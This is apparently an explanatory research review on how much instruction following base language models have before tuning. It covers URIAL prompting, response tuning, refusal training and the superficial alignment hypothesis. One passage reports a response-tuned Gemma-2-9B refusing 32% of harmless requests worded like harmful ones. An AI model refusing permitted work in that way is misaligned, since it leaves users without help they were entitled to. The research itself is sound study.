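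It is unclear what text the model received when it scored 6.61, so the score shouldn't count as proof that a base model answers well with no prompt at all. Zhao and colleagues describe the condition as the base model "without any in-context example", and they label a similar result "no prompt". Neither phrase makes clear whether the question stood alone or under URIAL's headings. If it stood under the headings, the score only shows how well a base model does with a simple template. If it stood alone, the score is more surprising, because the model was answering bare requests, as Qwen2.5 did. Zhao and colleagues also tested a prompt with the rules but no examples, so their prompts without examples were not always empty.

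It doesn't show that the examples are nearly worthless, either. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% against GPT-4 Turbo with no examples and 12.5% with three random ones from SkillMix. An answer can earn a decent mark by itself and still lose almost every comparison with a strong opponent. (GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, so imitating them may also have brought the model closer to the style that the judge preferred.)

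### Stating a rule and showing an example

Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's rules made no clear difference, which is some evidence against Yang's proposal, but the rules in the version they tested had little specific content. They mainly told the assistant that it was good at many things and should give well-structured, comprehensive answers. That version also had no rule against harmful content, and it used different examples from the 2023 version, including a sum about hair clips and the turkey recipe. A base model might ignore advice to be comprehensive but still follow a more specific rule.

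Safety is a better test, because the 2023 version of URIAL explicitly forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-2-7B on URIAL's written instructions, with and without its examples, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety. The safety score was 2.24 without the examples and 4.42 with them. The average over all six qualities rose from 2.98 to 4.15 when the examples were added.

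Including one refusal among the examples in a prompt can raise a base model's safety score. Llama-2-7B scored 2.81 with three ordinary examples, and 4.45 with two ordinary examples and one refusal. Mistral-7B scored 4.13 without a refusal and 4.89 with one. Some base models already refuse some harmful requests, and Mistral-7B may have scored higher than Llama-2-7B without a refusal example because it had more of that tendency.

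Llama-2-7B largely failed to follow a plainly worded rule until it was given an example of somebody following it. These scores can't show whether it recognised what the rule required.

This is a mixed result for the proposal. URIAL uses ordinary words and the kind of layout that the models would have met in pretraining, so it belongs to "natural language space" in two of the possible senses of Yang's phrase. Its meaning matters as well, since the answers have to fit the queries. But the sentences that say what the developers want contributed little, and most of the effect came from the sample answers. This weakens the best argument for using language, which was that words can convey an aim before anyone has collected examples of it. Someone who wanted one of these models to be frank but not cruel with patients would apparently have had to write frank and kind sample answers, then hope that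 the manner carried over to other cases. The experience with follow-up questions suggests that it often wouldn't carry over.

None of these experiments gave a base model a harmless rule with an obvious effect, such as "answer in one sentence", and then checked whether the answers got shorter. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier. A base model trained on instructions during midtraining might respond to written rules much more readily, but Yang could hardly attribute that to ordinary text.

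### Copying a manner

If examples do most of the work, it helps to know what makes a good one. Hua and colleagues measured this directly. For a sample answer c and a quality v, such as clarity, they defined the *value impact* as the average over a set of queries of

v(response with c in the prompt) − v(response without c)

They computed it on 50 queries for a pool of candidate examples and kept the best ones. An answer with numbered steps for making coffee in a French press improved helpfulness and clarity the most. Safety improved most with a refusal to write insults about a classmate that also suggested talking to a teacher or counselor.

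GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in 20 good examples of ordinary questions, using different styles. The original examples raised the average rating by 0.18. When the answers were longer, friendlier and divided into three parts (an introduction, numbered steps and a summary), the examples raised it by 1.02. The questions hadn't changed, so most of the extra benefit came from the way the answers were written.

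However, GPT-4o was also the judge, and it may well prefer answers that imitate its own writing. Answer length is another possible confound. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the prompt with three restyled examples of ordinary questions beat URIAL on all three models that Hua and colleagues tested. They say that length doesn't explain this, but that prompt's answers were longer than URIAL's on every model, averaging 277 words on Mistral-7B against URIAL's 197.

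Even with this much optimisation, the overall gains were small. On Lin and colleagues' test, Hua and colleagues' best all-round prompt scored 4.60 with Mistral-7B, compared with 4.50 for URIAL. The two were nearly level with Llama-2-7B, at 4.16 and 4.15, and URIAL was slightly ahead with OLMo-7B. Together with the plateau Zhao and colleagues found, these results suggest that a short prompt with a few polished answers already achieves most of what this kind of prompt can with a model of that size.

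### Changing the wording

URIAL always has the same layout, but people phrase their requests in many ways. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested how much differences in phrasing affect recent base models. They used 11 datasets, mostly of classification and short-answer questions, with between 5 and 15 wordings of the task for each. In one dataset, the model has to choose the likelier cause of an event, such as whether somebody couldn't see the movie screen because a couple was whispering or because a tall person was sitting in front. One wording of this task is "Select the most plausible cause", while another describes a user who is hesitating between two options and wants help.

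They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the expected answer. For each dataset, they recorded the average, best and worst scores across all wordings. Some models got no examples, and others got four solved examples from the same task, in the same wording. For comparison, they instruction-tuned the models on 48 other datasets, using one wording for each.

| Model | Condition | Worst wording | Average | Best wording |
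|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No examples | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four examples | 0.211 | 0.375 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.519 | 0.639 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-8B | No examples | 0.191 | 0.434 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four examples | 0.469 | 0.660 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.416 | 0.634 | 0.753 |

Without examples, none of the wordings worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The model may still have sometimes chosen the right cause. Sadrieh and Štefánik say that the untuned Llama models mostly failed to answer in the required format, and a correct answer inside a rambling paragraph overlaps poorly with an expected answer of a few words. But four examples show the format clearly, and the model still did much worse with them than after tuning. The examples even had an advantage, since they came from the task itself, while the tuned model had never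 trained on that kind of task.

Qwen3-8B was far better without examples, but its score more than tripled from the worst wording to the best. Someone who tried only one prompt could have concluded that it follows instructions quite well or hardly at all. After instruction tuning, Qwen3-8B was still sensitive to wording, with a gap of about a third of a point between its best and worst scores.

With four examples, Qwen3-8B slightly outperformed its single-wording tuned version on average. It was the only one of the four models to outperform its tuned version, and its pretraining corpus contained synthetic instructions. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, averaged 0.457 with four examples, more than Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 13 times as many parameters. The instructions in Qwen3's pretraining data are an obvious possible explanation, although the two families' training differs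 in many other ways.

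## What tuning without instructions reveals

A prompt with sample answers makes a base model more helpful, but the samples usually show which answers go with which requests, so the improvement doesn't reveal how much the model understood beforehand. A cleaner test is to train a base model on good responses with the instructions deleted, so that the training data never pairs a response with a request. If the model then gives suitable answers to new requests, it presumably learned to match responses to requests during pretraining.

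Hewitt and colleagues call this *response tuning*. Hewitt expected it to produce a nonsense model, and ran the experiment only to confirm that it didn't work.

### Training on responses alone

With k training examples, the two objectives are:

Instruction tuning: minimise (1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Response tuning: minimise (1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

The second objective teaches the model only what good responses look like in general. The chat template stays the same, but the user's turn is empty during training and contains the instruction at test time.

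Hewitt and colleagues tested response tuning, which trains a model on responses without their instructions, using the 1,030 examples in LIMA. They compared each model with the same base model instruction-tuned on the same data. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons untuned and 43.3% after response tuning. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. Both response-tuned models came close to winning half their comparisons, so including the instructions made a fairly small difference. The OLMo result matters because its developers didn't deliberately include instruction data in pretraining.

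Response-tuned models might follow instructions because the chat markers contain the words "user" and "assistant". But with the letters A and B in place of those words, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8%. Many responses might also begin by restating the question, which would put the instruction back into the training data. GPT-4 found 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement. Response-tuned OLMo then had a win rate of 43.3%, about the same as before.

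*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the opposite approach, training on the instructions as well as the responses, so that the model also learns to predict what people ask. This helps most when there are few training examples, or when the instructions are long and the responses short. The proposed explanation is that the model overfits less to the responses, which can happen even if it doesn't understand instructions any better.

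### Ranking responses

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already ranks the answers to a request correctly, but still needs this training because it ranks some other text, such as another request, above all of them. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable, so the model then gives the answer it already ranked highest.

To test this, they drew two instruction-response pairs at random, (q, r) and (q′, r′), and checked whether

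p(r | q) > p(r′ | q)

A model has the *response ranking capability* when it gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. On instruction-response pairs from Alpaca, Llama-2-7B did this 80.4% of the time as a base model and 77.4% after instruction tuning. OLMo did it 74.5% and 74.3% of the time, respectively.

A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%, because the two responses are drawn the same way and either is equally likely to be more probable overall. The scores are therefore direct evidence that these base models *recognise* which response fits the instruction, and instruction tuning didn't make them any better at it.

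A model can often pass this test just by matching topics, because the random second response is usually about a different subject, so the test can't show whether the model distinguishes an egg-free tiramisu from a classic one. The test also favors short responses, because it compares the total probabilities of whole responses and every extra token lowers the total. A one-line answer to the wrong question can therefore beat a two-page answer to the right one. Some of the failures probably reflect length rather than a lack of understanding.

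Later work also finds that tuning changes which responses models generate more than how they rank them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning leaves the average probability of responses largely unchanged. But an average over a long response could hide a large change in its first few tokens, which is often where a base model goes wrong.

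*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares how well OLMo 2 models keep track of things in a story before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised accuracy on explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It didn't improve scores on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the smallest model's score on that measure fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could evidently keep track of the story but were bad at answering questions about it.

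### Poems, recipes and chess

Response tuning may work because it shows the model a wide variety of good responses. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues put the instructions back in the training data but took all the examples from a single task, which would make the data a poor guide to most requests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B, win rate (%) | OLMo-7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
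| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Maths word problems with worked solutions | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems, given their titles | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs, given a description | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes, given the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games, given the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Models trained only on maths, poems, code or recipes give fairly ordinary answers to ordinary requests, with only traces of their training. The poem-tuned model, for example, mostly doesn't answer in verse. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as in an ingredient list, then gave a somewhat coherent answer. The maths-tuned model solved word problems in the style of its training data. It answered most other requests normally, but ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how the maths data marks a final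 answer.

Chess is the exception, because the chess-tuned models responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because games begin with one of a few standard moves, so the model assigns very high probability to those ways of starting a response. Chess is also the only one of the five tasks with no requests or answers in English. Perhaps a model has to see requests made in words and fulfilled, even if the response is always a poem. We can't tell which explanation is right from one failed dataset.

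Task variety matters, since the best single-task result for Llama-2-7B is about 20 points below response tuning. But a developer who trains a base model for one narrow job may still end up with a general chatbot, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend giving such a model the same safety tests as a general chatbot.

### How three rules change the output

The hand-written rules that raised Llama-2-7B's win rate to 24.4% work as a second, very crude language model. For each candidate token w after the text x, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities:

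p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the results sum to one. The rules give each token a score s, and p_rules is proportional to e^s.

Two of the rules penalise repetition and gradually favor stopping. The remaining rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers the left angle bracket, which opens a chat marker, because the base model tends to repeat the template. It also lowers words such as "I" and "should", with which the model often begins to avoid the question. Line breaks, list and heading symbols, and the exclamation mark get a small bonus. Without this rule the win rate falls to 16.3%. (The bonuses may also help by making the answers look more like what the judge prefers.)

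Suppose the model has started to describe tiramisu and four tokens could come next. The base probabilities here are invented, but the scores are real.

| Next token | Base model (%) | With the rules, after 20 tokens (%) | With the rules, after 100 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiramisu", already used | 50 | 32.8 | 2.6 |
| Left angle bracket | 30 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| "Whisk", not yet used | 19 | 55.8 | 4.4 |
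| End-of-sequence token | 1 | 9.8 | 92.9 |

Under greedy decoding, the base model would start another sentence with "Tiramisu". After 20 tokens, the penalties lower the first two candidates to about 11% and 0.5%, while the end-of-sequence token rises to about 3% and "Whisk" stays at 19%, so the model moves on to the method. Dividing these values by their total gives the percentages in the table. If the same choice came up after 100 tokens, the end-of-sequence token would be far ahead, and the model would stop.

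The rules contain nothing about tiramisu or cooking. "Whisk" wins because the base model already considered it a reasonable way to continue. This makes the adapter cleaner evidence than response tuning, because no training data could have taught the model which answers fit. (In the code printed with the paper, the repetition penalty appears to cover the words of the instruction too, which would discourage the model from repeating the request.)

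The answers are still not very good. Hewitt and colleagues show three that they didn't cherry-pick, and say that only one, an explanation of kickball, is a good answer. The question about state names got general facts about the United States. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that single-task training teaches a model these particular rules. But they have shown that a very simple change can be enough to turn a base model into a poor but recognisable assistant.

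### Human raters and newer models

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning on four newer base models. They trained on the responses from Alpaca (in a version written by GPT-4), from LIMA, and from Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. Three students then rated answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. These are the results for Alpaca:

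| Base model | Unacceptable answers, untuned (%) | Trained on responses alone (%) | Trained on instructions and responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99 | 13 | 8 |

The other two datasets gave somewhat worse results, but no response-tuned model had more than 18% of its answers rejected. Averaged over the three datasets, the larger Gemma model gave acceptable answers 90% of the time and the smaller one 84%. This modestly supports Yang's expectation that larger base models follow instructions better, although the larger Gemma was also trained on four times as much text.

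His worry about lost abilities also has some support. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers the students nearly always rejected, averaged 59.9% across six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model averaged 56.2% after instruction tuning on Alpaca and 54.1% after response tuning.

### Why untuned models get such different scores

Zhao and colleagues found that untuned Llama-3.1-8B, given no examples, scored 6.25 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench. That score is hard to reconcile with a 94% rejection rate for the same model, or with Llama-2-7B's 2.4% win rate.

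Part of the difference arises because the tests measure different things. The prompted models that scored about 7 on MT-Bench won only 7% to 9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. But this can't explain all of the difference, because Hewitt and colleagues' opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, which should be far easier to beat than GPT-4 Turbo. An and colleagues' raters also judged whether each answer was acceptable without comparing it with another.

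Llama-2-7B is also older and weaker than the two models that Zhao and colleagues scored without examples, but this difference doesn't explain the high rejection rate for Llama-3.1-8B.

Prompt layout and decoding settings probably account for much of the remaining difference. Hewitt and colleagues put the request between chat markers that a base model has rarely seen, and An and colleagues seem to have done the same. Zhao and colleagues used a repetition penalty, while the other two groups mention none for their untuned models. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated responses to the 800 ordinary instructions in Lin and colleagues' test. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.16 with a simple template and a mild repetition penalty, while untuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 2.12 in An and colleagues' experiment. Llama-2-7B is the weaker model, so layout and decoding apparently mattered more than the choice of model.

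The students' guidelines also counted repeated statements and unrelated content as unacceptable. A base model could therefore fail by answering correctly and then adding an unrelated question.

The 2.4% and the 94% come from base models given an unfamiliar layout and little to stop them from rambling, while the fair MT-Bench scores come from base models given some help. Nobody seems to have tested one model under every combination of these conditions, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes. Researchers still don't rely on instructions alone. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives base models three worked examples, so that a failure to follow the instruction isn't mistaken for an inability to do the task.

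### Whether the responses still teach the task

One objection is that a response contains a lot of information about its instruction. For example, one response in LIMA explains why airlines dim the cabin lights for takeoff, and a reader could easily guess the question from it. Removing the restated questions doesn't remove this information. A model tuned on a thousand such responses might have learned from them that its job is to explain things people want explained.

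The objection is partly right, because response tuning does teach a model that an answer should follow the assistant's marker and that the answer should end. But the user's turn is empty throughout training, so the model gets no practice at using a request to choose between answers and must have learned that ability in pretraining.

An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. The passages had an assistant's manner but included no examples of answering a question. On the same 1-to-5 scale, the model's average rating rose from 2.12 to 3.24, compared with 3.39 after training on the responses in Dolly and 3.70 after training on those in LIMA. The news-tuned model could explain how to make a French omelette, in the concise style of a news report.

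The pretraining data could still have contained instructions and answers. An and colleagues argue that their base models can't have seen much text in the chat template, because they respond so badly without tuning. This is only weak evidence about other instruction data, since developers can add instructions without any markers, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. The results for early OLMo models are more convincing. In An and colleagues' version of the experiment, response-tuned OLMo-7B had a 37% win rate against its instruction-tuned counterpart, slightly lower than Hewitt and colleagues found.

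The same doubt applies to *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), which tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base during instruction tuning and concluded that a small amount of instruction data is enough to bring out instruction following. Qwen's developers had been adding instruction data to pretraining since before Qwen2.

### Learning to refuse without seeing a harmful request

A harder test is whether a model can learn from responses alone to treat some requests differently from others. An and colleagues mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, without the harmful requests that had prompted them. They then tried the models on four sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the four sets, the models trained with Alpaca responses refused this often:

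| Base model | Responses alone, no refusals added (%) | Responses alone, 500 refusals (%) | Instructions and responses, 500 refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 88 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 62 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21 | 49 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 45 | 90 |

An and colleagues say that refusal rates after response tuning approach those of instruction-tuned models. That is true for Gemma-2-9B, but the gap is large for the other three models. The result also depends on the choice of ordinary responses. With LIMA's responses, Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% of the time after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning.

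A model could reach a high refusal rate by refusing everything, so An and colleagues also used a test set that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones worded to resemble them. Response-tuned Gemma-2-9B refused 91% of the harmful requests in that set and 32% of the harmless ones. It refused too many harmless requests, but the gap between the two rates shows that it was responding to more than alarming words.

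The refusals helped the model somewhat, because they often state a rule, such as that the assistant can't give instructions on how to commit a crime. The model still had to infer which requests the rule covered, since the training data contained no requests. This is closer to what Yang hopes for than anything in the prompting experiments, where Llama-2-7B largely failed to follow a written safety rule until the prompt also showed somebody following it. The model here also learned from examples of somebody applying the rule, but those examples didn't need to include the requests being refused.

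Prompting gives a similar result. An and colleagues removed the queries from URIAL's examples, leaving only the answers, including a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did about as well with this prompt as with the full one, both on safety and on the other qualities.

### Where the instructions matter

Response-tuned models fall furthest behind instruction-tuned ones on detailed requirements. An and colleagues measured this with InFoBench, which splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts how many the response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the requirements before tuning, 69% after training on Alpaca's responses alone and 77% after training on the full instruction-response pairs. The figures for Gemma-2-9B were 28%, 74% and 79%. Across the four models, response tuning produced 80% to 90% of the improvement that instruction tuning did.

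One instruction was to write five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, with semicolons between the keywords. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned version got both details right. During pretraining, these models seem to have learned what kind of answer a request calls for more thoroughly than they learned to follow every detail of it. That fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that the connection between the words of an instruction and the task is weaker in base models.

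If so, a small tuning set might be enough for a passable assistant but not for a precise one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found this pattern when it compared small, carefully selected tuning sets with the full data. The selected sets improved knowledge and answer quality, but the full data did better on IFEval, which automatically checks requirements such as length, format and keywords. The proposed explanation is that precise instruction following depends on tuning data that covers enough kinds of instruction.

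Developers can also teach a model to follow instructions precisely without showing it any example responses. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a model writes its own responses to instructions and receives a reward when a program confirms that it met the requirements. Base models trained this way scored 88.2 (Llama-3.1-8B), 87.8 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 70.4 (OLMo 2) on IFEval. Post-trained versions of the same models scored 92.2, 89.1 and 74.5 after the same training.

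This method can only reward something the model already does at least occasionally, so the base models must have met some of the requirements before training. How often they did so is unknown, because the researchers didn't score the base models before training, citing their lack of a chat template. The final scores therefore can't show how much of this precision the models learned in training and how much training only brought out.

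## How much post-training adds to a base model

The question of how much training teaches a model and how much it only brings out existing abilities also applies to post-training as a whole. A well-written prompt might replace much of post-training, as Yang hopes, if post-training mainly brings out what a base model can already do, but it is a poor substitute if post-training teaches new abilities.

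### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text as a joker, an encyclopedia or a patient expert, and on this view alignment selects among them. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

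"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of them, wikiHow 200, and a Reddit forum for short fiction 150. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than the other assistant's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also beat a version of LLaMA-65B tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

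Ties count in LIMA's favor here, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. After training on 13 examples of full or partial refusals, LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit.

The experiment shows that a thousand examples can produce a good chatbot. It's weaker evidence about where abilities come from, because the workers chose the answers they preferred without checking them against correct ones.

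### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing chat models with their base models. Their method works as follows:

1. The chat model answers a request with greedy decoding.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the request and everything the chat model has written so far.
3. The researchers rank all tokens by the base model's probabilities and find the rank of the token that the chat model chose.

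A position is *unshifted* if the base model ranks the aligned model's token first, *marginal* if it ranks it second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks it lower. Over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length mostly fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, and they became rarer as the answers went on.

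Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the hypothesis. But the chat model writes all the preceding text, so the base model never has to continue from its own choices. If agreement at each position were independent, the chance of agreeing 20 times in a row would be 0.777²⁰, or about 0.6%. After the first disagreement, the base model on its own would be writing a different text. With a bare request for tiramisu, a single disagreement over whether to begin an answer or another request determines what follows.

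Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how far a few tokens can reach. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths by reinforcement learning, then let the untrained base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' top choices differed, they inserted the trained model's token and let the base model continue from there. This happened at about 4% of positions. The average response went from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. (Four percent of such a long response is still about 250 tokens.)

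An agreement of 77.7% also isn't enough by itself to show that two models know the same things, because much of any text is easy to predict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different*, ran the same comparison between a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter base model. The small model presumably knew far less, yet it agreed with the large one at roughly 70% of positions.

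The change in disagreement over a response is more telling. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model falls and stays low, but disagreement between the reasoning model and the base model fell to about 20% of positions and then climbed back to about 30%. Model size doesn't explain this, since a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout. The disagreements clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These words affect more than style, because a model that writes "wait" is likely to check its work next. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not as superficial as instruction following.

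### The shortest program that does the job

Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They describe a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The *task complexity* at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

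C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program P can also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. A program that answers maths problems from scratch would be very long because it would have to handle English and arithmetic. With access to a language model, it might only need to specify the format. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many complex tasks.

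No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each, which gives an upper limit on the true complexity. The programs adapt a model in three ways:

- A prompting program stores a prompt and puts it in front of every input.
- A training program stores some examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
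- An adapter program stores a small set of additional weights.

The first two kinds store their text compressed using the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicts well adds very little to the length. Standard Python libraries don't count toward the length.

The starting models were SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before their developers added instruction datasets. This makes them cleaner base models than most. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The Python script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompting program, the prompt added only about 650 bits.

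A program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long as the shorter one, brought the same model to 78.4%, which is six points higher.

Getting the best score out of a smaller base model took much more, for instruction following as well as maths:

| Base model | Test | Best score found (%) | Approximate program length for that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K, maths | 58.4 | 6.2 gigabytes |
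| SmolLM3 3B | IFEval, instructions | 49.6 | just over 1.25 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K, maths | 67.6 | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval, instructions | 68.5 | 3.1 megabytes |

An Olmo 3 network with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, still scored up to 26.6% on IFEval after it was adapted, so other IFEval scores should be compared with that baseline. Some of the benchmark's rules, such as a ban on commas, are presumably easy to satisfy with nonsense. The same network scored 1.1% on maths.

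After post-training, SmolLM3's best scores rose to 82.8% on GSM8K and 70.5% on IFEval. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, though often only with a long program, and that post-training allows a short program to reach it.

This is a helpful way to think about post-training, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because midtraining also happens between the two checkpoints. Midtraining used about 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo 3 7B, far more than either model's post-training. Both models' post-training also included data made for these two tests.

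Program length also excludes the work of finding the program, so a short program can still depend on a great deal of post-training. For IFEval, the researchers had a reasoning version of Olmo 3 write ten responses to each training instruction and kept the correct ones. That model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same instructions.

A short program can change behavior a lot. For example, one bit is enough to specify whether an assistant helps with burglaries or refuses.

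### How much a prompt can carry

The same accounting puts a limit on what a prompt can tell a model. URIAL's prompt has 1,011 tokens, and Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000. Choosing one token out of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits, so the whole prompt carries at most

1,011 × 14.97 ≈ 15,100 bits

That is about 1.9 kilobytes. The real figure is much lower because this calculation treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The prompt's 671 words are roughly 4,000 characters long. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, they contain around 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte.

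The weights of Llama-2-7B take up about 14 gigabytes, far more than a prompt. With URIAL's prompt, the base model nearly matched the chat model on ordinary requests, so almost everything in those answers must have come from the weights. A short prompt can have this effect because it only has to pick out something the model has already learned.

The best IFEval program for Olmo 3 7B is over 1,600 times as long as the upper limit for URIAL's prompt. The program's length is also only an upper limit, and a much shorter program may exist. But if the estimate is close to the true minimum, no prompt of URIAL's length could bring the model to its best score. That would fit the earlier results, in which a few sample answers made a passable assistant but meeting precise requirements depended more on training.

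### What more examples buy

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one kind of task at a time, including maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. The scores roughly followed a power law,

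P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplied the score by about the same factor, with no sign of levelling off after the first thousand.

They also gave Llama-3-8B either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better.

| Training data | Maths, correct (%) | Maths, preferred by the judge (%) | Two-step questions, correct (%) | Two-step questions, preferred by the judge (%) |
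|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7 | 84.4 | 21 | 20 |
| The task itself | 46.5 | 0.24 | 36 | 57 |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a serious problem for evidence based on win rates, including much of the evidence for the hypothesis. A model can easily learn a chatbot's style from a thousand examples, and a judge that rewards that style may not notice that the answers are wrong.

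Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They infer that the models didn't acquire all their abilities in pretraining, but allow that the models may instead have learned to apply their reasoning better. The continued fall in reasoning errors is consistent with both explanations, because more examples could make an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one.

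Their test with recent news shows how hard the distinction is to draw. They wrote questions about 100 events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Even with the relevant event stated in the prompt, the base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly. A version they had first trained on older two-step questions answered 86% correctly. The base model therefore lacked the ability or the tendency to use the information in the prompt.

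Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rejects the hypothesis but agrees with part of it. He thinks post-training mostly draws out a base model's potential, and compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams keep the same chassis all season but make the car much faster by working on everything around it. For example, the developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48, mainly by redoing the post-training.

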